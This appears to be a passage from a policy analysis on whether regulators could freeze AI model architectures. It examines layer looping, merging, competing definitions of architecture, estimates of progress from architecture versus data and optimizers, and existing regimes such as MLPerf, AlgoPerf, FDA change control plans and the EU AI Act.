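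Looping layers, which means running them more than once, raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.64 points on a test of expert knowledge. In a smaller model, looping four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. The researchers write that their method makes no "architectural changes", but it does change what the model computes from the same weights.

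How a model was trained also affects how well it performs when some of its layers are repeated. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that running the middle layers again consistently improved models that had gained layers during training.

### Training a model to loop

Training can make much longer loops useful. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted TinyLlama, which has 22 layers and about a billion parameters, into a looped model. The conversion kept four early layers as an opening, eight later ones as a loop and the last four as an ending, and discarded the other six. On each pass, a small added matrix combines the loop's previous output with the opening's output, which keeps information about the text available to the loop.

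The converted model has about 73% of the original's weights outside the embedding and output tables. With 32 loops, each token nevertheless passes through

4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers

After 52 billion tokens of further training, the looped model scored 26.5% on school mathematics with one loop and 51.2% with 32. The original design scored 45.2% after training on the same data.

Looping is the most important case for a regulator who relies on reading a model's reasoning, because the extra loops produce no text. By Redwood Research's formula for opaque serial depth, TinyLlama has a depth of about 1,560 on a text of 1,024 tokens, and the looped version has a depth of about 18,700. The looped version is a small model with fewer weights than the original, but by this measure it is deeper than any open model that reasons in text.

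Depth may overstate how much reasoning the loops add. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that in many looped models, each repeated layer settles into producing the same output on every pass. Further loops after that point add depth but probably little reasoning.

Looping also adds computation for every token. If a model has *N* layers and repeats *m* of them once, each token takes about (*N* + *m*)/*N* times as much computation, or 1.25 times as much when eight layers out of 32 are repeated. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) gave looped and ordinary models identical further training on up to about half a billion tokens. Looping raised the average score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 48.3%, but brought no significant gain at 4 or 9 billion. Forcing the small ordinary model to stop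 reasoning and answer before it ran out of space raised its score to 54% without extra computation, although looping still helped when both models were forced to do this.

This is good evidence against adding loops to larger models with little training. It is weaker evidence against loops that get more training, since successful conversions have used tens of billions of tokens, and developers have trained looped models from scratch on up to 7.7 trillion. OpenAI's decision to loop part of Astra suggests that looping can be worth the compute in frontier models.

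### A model made from approved parts

If a developer builds a model entirely from the layers of two approved models, those approvals are a poor reason to approve the new one. The order of layers matters, and even swapping two neighbouring layers makes a language model worse, according to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. Repetition matters too, because running eight approved layers in a loop 32 times performs a much longer hidden computation than anyone tested.

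Averaging the weights of two models with the same design has the strongest case for automatic approval. It adds no depth and no new connections, so a regulator who cares only about readable reasoning could reasonably allow it. But SOLAR's merged version was better at mathematics than either of the models it was made from, and a dangerous ability could improve in the same way. A regulator who relies on tests of behaviour should therefore treat the merged model as new.

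An approval could instead cover a set of layers, the order in which they may run, and the maximum number of passes. Ng's model would then need approval for 87 passes, no matter how the file stored it.

### How the definitions and rules apply

| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting layers that at first do nothing | Same | Same | New | New |
| SOLAR's 32 to 48 layers, or stacking layers from two models | Same | Same | New | New |
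| Narrowing every layer equally | Same | Same | New | New |
| Setting individual weights to zero | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Averaging weights or task arithmetic | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Running seven layers twice | Same | Same if drawn as extra layers, new if drawn as a loop | New | New |
| McLeish and colleagues' loop | Depends on the name | New | New | New |

Under the full-function definition, inserting layers that do nothing creates a new architecture, even though every output stays the same. Averaging two models changes the outputs but not the architecture. The definition excludes the weights, so it can't replace a test of what a model does. The graph definition has a more serious gap, because a developer could describe a loop as a longer stack of ordinary layers. To close this gap, a regulator would have to limit the number of layers each token passes through, counting repeats.

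A whitelist would restrict these methods unevenly. Making Minitron 8B took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, including running the original model for its predictions, so it would need no approval under the draft agreement. Training the earlier NVIDIA model of that size took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and would need approval. So would a later Minitron in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), which has 8 billion parameters and took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to distill on 380 billion tokens. McLeish and colleagues' conversion took at most about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the threshold. Ng's repeated layers would be exempt because the draft excludes methods that don't change the weights. Averaging changes the weights, but it probably isn't a training run, since it doesn't optimize them.

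A cap on opaque serial depth comes closer to separating harmless changes from worrying ones. Averaging leaves depth unchanged and removing layers lowers it. Ng's repetition raises it by about 9%, SOLAR's method by half, and the TinyLlama conversion twelvefold. But the looped TinyLlama could run about 175 loops before reaching a cap of 100,000, so only a limit on the relative increase in depth would restrict it.

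Under a threshold based on parameters, the looped TinyLlama would count as a smaller model than the original. A behavioural rule would work better, but only if the company tested the model at the highest number of loops it allowed. With the same weights, the model solves about a quarter of the school mathematics problems with one loop and half with 32, and an operator can change the number of loops with one setting.

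## How much capability can be gained while the architecture stays fixed

Even if a regulator closed every gap described so far and nobody could change an approved design, developers could still improve the data and the optimizer, and train for longer. How much the rule would slow AI down depends on how much progress comes from new designs. Published estimates of the share of progress due to the transformer alone range from a fifth to nearly three quarters.

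### What the transformer was worth

Researchers usually express progress in training methods as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the FLOP needed to reach a given loss.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains from the published results of 230 models. Of these, 103 were transformers and most of the others were recurrent networks. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its date. By their estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every eight to nine months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. From 2012 to 2023 this adds up to a gain of about 22,000. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2, with a plausible range of 3 to 46. Because gains multiply, its share of the total is a ratio of logarithms:

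log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.2

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, changing one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalization or the optimizer, and measured how much computation each change saved. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings overlapped, so the measured combined reduction was a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results.

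The exception was the switch from the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, to the transformer. A model's loss, less a minimum that no training removes, falls roughly as a power of the training compute *C*. If the exponent is *a* for the new design and *b* for the old one, then

gain ∝ *C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

With exponents of 0.1 and 0.075, for example, the gain doubles each time compute grows sixteenfold. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage.

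| Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 22,000 | 3,360 |
| From the transformer | 7.2 | 352 |
| From everything else | About 3,000 | About 10 |

A rule that froze language models as LSTMs in 2016 would therefore have either slowed progress slightly or stopped it almost completely. Gundlach and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference. A formula that gives the transformer one fixed multiplier can't represent an advantage that grows with compute. Since compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, the growing advantage would be counted as progress that came with time. But their own figure of 352 is extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters. They also found very little research on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers.

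The older estimate also has weaknesses. Ho told MIT CSAIL that a lack of good data made the formula hard to fit. The study also does not measure skills such as coding. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

After 2017, design mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, which corrected a habit of making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. All the other changes they counted gave a combined gain of 2.6. A regulator who had frozen the transformer's graph in 2017 would have allowed the Chinchilla correction, because it only changes sizes. Under the shape definition, a developer could have trained the approved model for longer but could not have built the smaller one.

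The apparent speed of progress also depends on the starting point. Mixture-of-experts transformers seem to improve by 63% a year as compute grows when measured against an LSTM, but their gain over a dense transformer is a constant factor of 2. The dense transformer is the relevant baseline for a regulator who would freeze today's dense designs.

### Better data since 2019

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer data with the gains from newer models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text collection and one published model, with its architecture, optimizer and training settings. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0. Moving from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 gave a gain of 3.7, which includes the effect of newer optimizer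 settings as well as the newer design.

The two gains overlap, so their joint effect is smaller than their product, which is 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Data alone gave 1.51 times a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore halves every 18 months if both the model and the data improve, and every 20 months if only the data does. Freezing the whole model side in 2019 would have added about two months to each halving, though the error ranges of the two rates overlap.

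This result holds only for small models. Patel and Han point out that large models have more capacity to spare and may depend less on careful filtering. They think model research mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect.

Some of the data gain may also come from using text better. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection many times, which is inefficient. Gundlach guesses that, for the same amount of data, better text was worth a factor of 2 to 4. An architecture rule would permit both kinds of improvement.

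Falling training costs overstate progress in methods because they partly reflect cheaper chips. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), puts the cost of training a GPT-2-level model at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024, which would leave a roughly 50-fold cost reduction from data, design and everything else.

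### Optimizers and further training

The optimizer Muon is a clear example of a gain that leaves the design alone. An ordinary optimizer's update to a weight matrix may push hard in some directions and barely at all in others. Any such update can be written as

*G* = *U S V*ᵀ

where *S* lists the strength of the push in each direction. Muon replaces it with *UV*ᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If they were 10 and 0.1, both become 1. The exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which bring the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, reports that Muon needs about a third less data than Adam and adds less than 2% to the training time.

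Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanogpt-remixed*, trained nearly the same 12-layer transformer with Adam and with Muon. Adam took 10 minutes 15 seconds to reach the target loss and Muon took 6 minutes 7 seconds, making Muon about 1.7 times as fast. Muon also works at much larger scale, since Moonshot used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but that does not show how much time it saved. Gundlach and colleagues compared Adam with an older optimizer, plain stochastic gradient descent, and found that Adam's advantage stayed roughly constant as models grew. If Muon behaves similarly, it gives a one-time saving that does not grow with model size.

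One contest works almost like a perfectly enforced rule against changing the architecture. Contestants may change the optimizer, its schedule, the starting weights and related settings of a 124-million-parameter model, but not its architecture or data. According to *Leaderboard* (2026), raising the Muon optimizer's learning rate from 0.02 to 0.025, with slightly stronger weight decay, cut the number of training steps needed from 3,600 to 3,500. By May 2026 the best human entry needed 2,990. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reached 2,930 steps.

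Tuning and new optimizers removed 16% of the steps from a baseline that already used Muon. The contest doesn't limit the time per step, so the saving in computation may be smaller. The agents also built on methods that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required the agents to test only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

Training for longer can matter more than changing the architecture, as it did when NVIDIA converted a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Reinforcement learning also leaves the architecture unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although those models cost much more to run. That improvement is nearly as large as the gain from six years of better public data, and an architecture rule would have allowed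 the shift.

### Sorting the speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun is an older contest with looser rules. People compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, and they may change almost anything except the training text. According to METR's April 2026 analysis, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years.

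Jordan briefly describes each of the first 20 improvements, which brought the time down to 2.93 minutes. The table sorts them by those descriptions. The speedups multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| What the record changed | Records | Combined speedup | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 3 | 1.25 | 8% |
| Optimizer only | 2 | 1.41 | 13% |
| Systems only (faster code or number formats) | 3 | 1.33 | 10% |
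| Hyperparameters only | 1 | 1.02 | 1% |
| Data | 0 (forbidden) | None | 0% |
| Several kinds at once | 8 | 3.96 | 50% |
| One change that is hard to place | 3 | 1.62 | 18% |

Two thirds of the speedup therefore can't be separated into architectural and other gains. The second record, for example, cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4 by combining a tuned learning rate with rotary position encoding, and the list doesn't give separate times for the two changes. Depending on how one divides such records, architecture contributed a factor of anywhere from 1.25 to 8 to the fifteenfold speedup. Gundlach had Claude choose one category for every record, found that architecture contributed most, and calls the process inherently subjective. The ranking may be right, but choosing one category for a record that combines several kinds of change credits the entire improvement to that category.

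One hard case is the softcap, a limit on the model's output scores. Lowering it from 30 to 15 cut training time by 5%. This changes a number in the forward pass, so the model computes a different function, but METR classes it as a shallow change alongside hyperparameter tuning. Another record starts training with a short attention window and lengthens it along the way, so part of the design changes during training. A third moved attention to a new software library and at the same time raised the context from 1,024 tokens to 64,000.

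| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam to Muon, or better data | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Softcap from 30 to 15 | Same | Same | Same | New |
| A smaller model trained on more text | Same | Same | New | New |
| A window that grows during training | Same | Same, if the window is a size | New at each step | New at each step |

Someone submitted a speedrun time of 2.77 minutes using a better tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary. Jordan ruled it outside the contest because the tokens had to stay fixed. The speedrun's rules therefore count the tokenizer as part of the data, while the full-function definition counts it as part of the model.

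METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup in the records to directly applying published techniques, a 3.0-fold speedup to adapting them, and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas invented in the contest. A whitelist that included every published method would therefore have permitted more than half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### What AI agents change when they are free to choose

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives a coding agent a 630-line training program, a fixed time for each experiment and one score to improve. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) lists accepted changes including a multiplier on attention scores, a different attention window, regularization of some embeddings and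 new settings for Adam. The first two change what the model computes, and the others are part of the training recipe.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) tested the effect of an architecture rule directly. An agent improved a model of about 8.6 million parameters through five-minute experiments, either with or without permission to change the architecture. The score is bits per byte, where lower is better.

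| Training text | Starting model | Hyperparameters only | Design and hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| Molecules written as strings | About 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

On English text, design changes produced 81% of the gain. On molecules, the agent did better when it could not change the design, probably because the starting design was already good and experimenting with it wasted effort.

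The English result is the best public evidence that an architecture rule would prevent real gains in capability, but it is a share of a total improvement of only 2.6%. Wijaya also kept the data fixed, which removes the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's comparison. Some of the changes were only changes of size. For instance, the best English models shared a single key-value head among all their query heads, which the graph definition would allow.

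*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports a higher figure, with the choice of architecture explaining 94% of the variation in results on a vehicle collision detection task. This is a share of the variation, not a measure of how much results improved. The candidates included pretrained vision models such as SigLIP2, so choosing an "architecture" also meant choosing its weights and past training.

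Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave agents separate specialties. Of 1,197 submissions, 157 (13.1%) came from architecture specialists or involved architecture edits. The researchers call this a lower bound, because agents with other specialties sometimes rewrote the model's structure. In one case, a systems agent found that the attention code was slow and changed both the attention pattern and the software behind it. Later agents used the saved time to train on more text, and the score rose. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to design, software or data alone.

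Researchers' labels are no more consistent than those in the textbooks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent's log lists a new four-stage architecture under "configuration" because the edit only changed values in a settings file. A task called "Architecture Design" in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lets the agent change learning rates and batch sizes. *AutoScientists* (2026) avoids the problem by sorting its seven improvements according to what they achieved: more training steps in the time allowed, more parameters per token, or better use of each step.

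Agents have begun to set speedrun records too. Wang (2026) reports that an AI system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, which would make this 3% worth about $7,500.

### Gains that need both sides

Subtracting architecture's share of capability gains may understate the effect of a freeze, since some training methods work well only with a suitable architecture. Srivastava could not use Adam and Muon with exactly the same model. The version tuned for Adam shares weights between the embedding table and the output matrix, and the version tuned for Muon has a softcap. Sun made a similar point about MiniMax's models. If developers could not adapt the architecture, they might have to abandon some better optimizers.

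Patel and Han found little sign of this between models and data. A fixed effect for each model and one for each text collection together explained 88% of the variation in scores, which leaves at most 12% for combinations that work unusually well or badly together. Some of that remainder is noise, because they ran each combination in that comparison only once. The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured even suggests the opposite, because when two methods save some of the same computation, losing one raises the computation needed by less than its separate figure implies. A developer might make up the loss with a method like QK-Clip, which does in the optimizer much of what QK-norm does in the design.

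Scaling probably depends on design more than other sources of progress do. A larger training run can fail because gradients explode or memory runs out, and developers have often solved these problems by changing the model's design. Freezing GPT-2's design in 2019 might have made today's training runs impractical, whatever the data. A freeze now would do less harm at first because current designs already work at today's largest scales, but the harm would grow as developers tried to train larger models or handle longer texts.

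### Frontier laboratories

Most of these experiments are tiny by leading companies' standards. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft catalogue. Jordan expects some speedrun techniques not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. An early version of the speedrun did carry over to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small, and matched GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576.

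Small tests are worst at finding the changes that matter most, because a design whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, may look ordinary or even harmful at small scale. A company that can afford large experiments could have found such a design without it showing up in the public figures. It is equally possible that no company has found one, and that nearly all recent gains came from data and reinforcement learning.

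The public record also omits most failures, as METR notes, so outsiders cannot use it to tell how much effort each improvement took. Companies keep their own comparisons of designs and training methods at full scale. A regulator would need those records to estimate how much capability gain an architecture freeze would prevent, along with a rule for dividing the gains from changes that involve both architecture and training.

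## Rulebooks that already separate a model from its training

Any rule that froze an architecture would need officials who could decide whether each change was allowed. Several organizations already make such decisions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs two benchmarks that hold models fixed while entrants compete on speed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves planned changes to AI in medical devices, the EU requires companies to document their models' architectures, and software libraries group models into named classes.

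### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a target quality. Chip and server makers use it to compare hardware. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes results for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters.

The organizers can't simply give everyone the same program. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that even identical hyperparameters may be unfair because systems differ so much. A machine with thousands of chips has to process more text at each step than a machine with eight, and a larger batch usually needs a different learning rate.

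Entrants in MLPerf Training choose between two divisions. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, the closed division requires the same model and optimizer as the reference implementation, a program that MLCommons publishes for each test. Entrants may rewrite the program for their own hardware. The open division accepts any method that reaches the target quality and is meant to encourage faster models and optimizers.

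A rewritten program in the closed division has to be mathematically equivalent to the reference. According to 2021 slides by Kanter of MLCommons, programs may vary in things such as batch size, number formats and padding (filler that brings texts to the same length), but not in the number of layers or the order of the data. A company can thus merge two operations into one, or recalculate an intermediate result instead of storing it. By the same logic, it could run linear attention in either its parallel or its running-state form, but could not increase the number of layers from 32 to 40, even if the new layers did nothing at first.

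The equivalence has to hold during training as well as in the finished model. For example, a company could not replace parallel linear branches with a single layer, because that would require altering the gradients, and closed entries have to use the reference optimizer. Number formats are an exception to strict equivalence, because rounding to fewer bits changes the results slightly. A Dell Technologies paper on an earlier round describes a list of approved formats.

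MLCommons also requires each test to list the permitted optimizers and the hyperparameters that entrants may tune. In the test based on Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons says they may change only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of samples over which the learning rate warms up. The closed division fixes both the model and the optimizer, so entrants can't add a technique like QK-Clip, and nobody has to decide whether it belongs to the design or the recipe.

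Reference code also determines what a model's name refers to. The test based on Llama 3.1 405B replaces Meta's tokenizer with one that has only 32,000 entries, so that the trained model has to adapt to new tokens. Under the shape and full-function definitions, the altered model no longer has the architecture that Meta released. The change doesn't matter for the benchmark because every entrant starts from the same altered model.

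### How MLPerf catches and settles violations

Besides reading code, MLCommons uses runs of the reference to determine how many passes through the data a model normally needs. If an entry learned in fewer passes than the reference with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons scaled its time up to the expected number. For example, if the reference needs ten passes and an entry finishes in nine, after 90 minutes, its official time would be 100 minutes. A company would therefore gain nothing by changing the model to learn in fewer passes, even if no reviewer found the change.

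A regulator could use the same idea to detect an unlisted technique by its effect. But it would need a reference run at the same scale, and frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat for comparison. The test would also miss small improvements. MLCommons says most results outside imaging vary by very roughly 5%, which is as much as one change to the softcap saved in the NanoGPT speedrun. Variation of that size hardly matters when comparing computers, but a developer could combine many gains that are each too small to detect.

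Software checks the settings of each entry, which makes the decisions consistent but not always sensible. In yanghong5's *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, an entrant reports that the checker rejected a run because the learning rate was set to decay over 1,362,287 steps instead of 1,362,286. Someone still has to decide whether such a failure counts.

Under MLPerf's submission rules, a review committee that includes the entrants judges the entries. Entrants inspect one another's entries and file objections, which the committee reviews, and they can then revise their work. The committee aims for "grudging consensus", which means an outcome that members can accept even if they don't like it. MLCommons's draft rules for a related science benchmark require results to follow the "letter and spirit" of the rules. Entrants who break them lose the right to use the MLPerf name.

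Competitors are good referees here because they understand the code and have a reason to look for cheating. Frontier AI companies would also understand one another's designs, but they might prefer a lenient reading that each could use later. They would also have to show rivals their unpublished code. And a company that expected a large commercial advantage from a new design would not give up the design to keep a trademark.

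Engineers with a better optimizer can enter it in the open division, which takes some pressure off the committee. Under a legal freeze, a ruling against a design might end the work, so companies would fight much harder over each case. A regulator could reduce this pressure by allowing supervised research on new designs.

### AlgoPerf and the training algorithm

In AlgoPerf, the organizers supply a fixed model, along with the data, software and hardware, and contestants supply a training algorithm. For the first contest, contestants filled in a few functions that set up the optimizer, updated the weights, chose the batch size and selected training examples. The model and its training were therefore separate pieces of code, so nobody needed a general definition of architecture.

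Some cases still required rulings. The contest rules allowed an algorithm to choose a different update for each shape of weight matrix, as long as the method would work on any model, but not to detect a particular model and load settings prepared for it in advance. Both algorithms might contain the same kind of "if" statement, so a referee had to judge its purpose.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was another borderline case. The operation is part of the model's code, but contestants could set its rate as a hyperparameter. Letting them set the rate fits the full-function definition, since dropout is off when people use the finished model. Writing faster chip code did not count as a better training algorithm, although it would have shortened training time.

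The organizers treated small design changes as new tasks. They also tested entries on variants that, for example, used a different activation function or placed normalization elsewhere, to catch algorithms that suited only the known models. These variants would also be new architectures under the graph definition.

According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, ten teams submitted 18 algorithms under two sets of rules. Under one, contestants could specify a range of hyperparameters to try, but had to use the same range for every task. Under the other, the algorithm had to run without human tuning.

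| Rules | Winner | How it differs from Adam | Speedup over a well-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search range for all tasks | Distributed Shampoo | Takes account of how the weights within a matrix affect one another | About 30% |
| No outside tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | Averages the weights during training, so it needs no schedule for lowering the learning rate | About 10% |

These are good measurements of how much a better algorithm can gain with a fixed model, though the models were far smaller than frontier models. The organizers had already found that the ranking of optimizers can change with the architecture. The top entries still performed well when the tasks changed, which suggests that the best algorithms are not adapted to just one design.

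A regulator could copy the division of the code. A company would keep the approved model in a file locked by the regulator, and could change only the training program. An inspector could check the file in seconds. The company could still get the effect of some design changes by altering the training, as Ding and colleagues did. A regulator concerned with readable reasoning would find this acceptable, because nothing in the training program could add a loop to the locked file. The lock would also have to cover the software that runs the finished model, because an engineer could add a loop there later.

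Contestants had little reason to dispute where the line between a model and its training fell, because they published their code and were competing for prize money and reputation. According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, the organizers excluded some entries from the prize money, such as those from the working group's chairs or their employers. A regulator that hires its experts from AI companies would need similar conflict-of-interest rules.

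### Planned changes to medical devices

A manufacturer usually needs new authorization from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software because developers often retrain it. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first seeks authorization and can then make them without new authorization.

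FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes each change and the reason for it. The second sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and update devices, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

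One hypothetical example is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms, and promises that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, will stay within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer can release the retrained version if it passes the tests, but has to record the failure and drop the change if it fails for a reason that can't be resolved.

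The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled medical device software uses "architecture" loosely. Its examples of architecture modifications include "modifications to training hyperparameters or the number of nodes, layers, etc." On this reading, a new learning rate changes the architecture. But an appendix lists architecture and hyperparameters as one item, separate from loss functions and optimization methods. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* still mentions architecture under retraining.

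This loose wording does little harm, because the manufacturer has to justify and test the change whatever it is called. Two officials could disagree about whether a learning rate is architecture and still ask for the same evidence. The guidance works through 14 scenarios for six imaginary devices. The manufacturer can proceed in six of the scenarios and needs a new submission in the other eight. Each decision depends on whether the plan included the change and whether the manufacturer followed the plan, not on the architecture.

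- Skin-analysis software may run on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not on a heat-sensing camera, which the plan did not mention.
- A manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers. It needs a new submission, because it did not follow the agreed method.
- Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays learns to detect collapsed lungs equally well. The manufacturer needs a new submission before adding this function.

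The tests also guard against gradual decline in performance. The manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If each update were allowed to lower sensitivity by up to 1 percentage point and the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without failing a test.

An AI regulator could apply the same scheme to the 32-layer model. The company would submit a plan to add up to eight layers, with tests of dangerous abilities and of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. This would be more informative than the pre-approved "small modifications" in MIRI's draft agreement, because each change would have its own pass mark. But the FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes in a plan, and AI companies change far more than that between models.

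The bigger obstacle is that a medical device has a stated purpose, while a language model can be used for almost anything. In one scenario, the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to advertise this ability. If a language model became much better at finding flaws in software, the danger would be the same whether or not the company advertised the improvement. Tests chosen in advance might not detect the improvement.

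The FDA also has specialists who answer questions before a manufacturer commits itself. Its guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan would generally make a device adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction. An agency with such powers would be better suited to higher stakes than a committee like MLPerf's. Its officials would still need agreed tests, which exist for alarm sensitivity but not yet for whether a model can hide sabotage.

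### What the EU asks companies to record and compare

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that states "the architecture and number of parameters". Listing the two separately suggests that the number of parameters isn't part of the architecture, as in the family and graph definitions. But the Act doesn't define "architecture". It also requires a description of the design specifications, training methods, data and computation, so a company that files a detail under the wrong heading has still disclosed it.

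For the most capable models, the Act also requires, where applicable, a description of the "system architecture", meaning how the software components fit together. This could include the recursive software that feeds a model long texts in pieces.

The word "architecture" has a more direct legal effect in the exemption for open-source models. Providers of most such models can avoid the documentation duty if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A provider might wonder whether the architecture includes the router's balancing settings or the tokenizer. Other people need working code to run the weights, so publishing that code would answer most of the question.

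Retraining raises the harder problem of when a changed model becomes a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. DeepSeek's conversion of V3.1-Terminus to sparse attention took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and by the usual rule of thumb the pre-training of V3 took

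6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If an outside company had done the conversion, it would have used about 6% of the original computation and stayed well below the threshold. Officials can apply this test consistently if they have the records. But the test measures how much computation went into a change, so it would allow a conversion that added a loop if the conversion used little computation.

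The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lets a company do less testing for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk is already acceptable. For a model to qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The two models must also have no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

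So the code allows two architectures to differ if the difference does not matter for a particular risk. Reordering some operations to save time would pass. Running eight layers twice should not pass when the risk is sabotage, because it lengthens the hidden reasoning, even if benchmark scores stayed level. A model with an unchanged design but a new optimizer would fail if it scored much higher on the benchmarks.

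This is a sensible way to treat design changes, but two experts could easily disagree about what is foreseeable. The company makes the first judgment and has an interest in the answer. Because the condition covers only known differences, the company also has a reason not to investigate too closely. The scheme would be more reliable if an outside evaluator made the comparison, but the code lets companies skip independent evaluation for models that qualify as similarly safe.

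### Architecture classes in software libraries

Engineers also classify a model every time they load it. In Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, a settings file names the class of code that runs the model. The class defines the operations and how they connect, and the file supplies sizes such as the number of layers. This resembles the graph definition.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 used DeepSeek-V3's class. Moonshot arranged the weights to fit the class so that it didn't have to write new code, and gave the model a separate type name so that software could tell the two apart. Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts in each sparse layer instead of 256, and 64 attention heads instead of 128. The two models therefore share an architecture under the family and graph definitions but not under the shape definition. Their training also differed because Moonshot used QK-Clip, which the class does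 not record.

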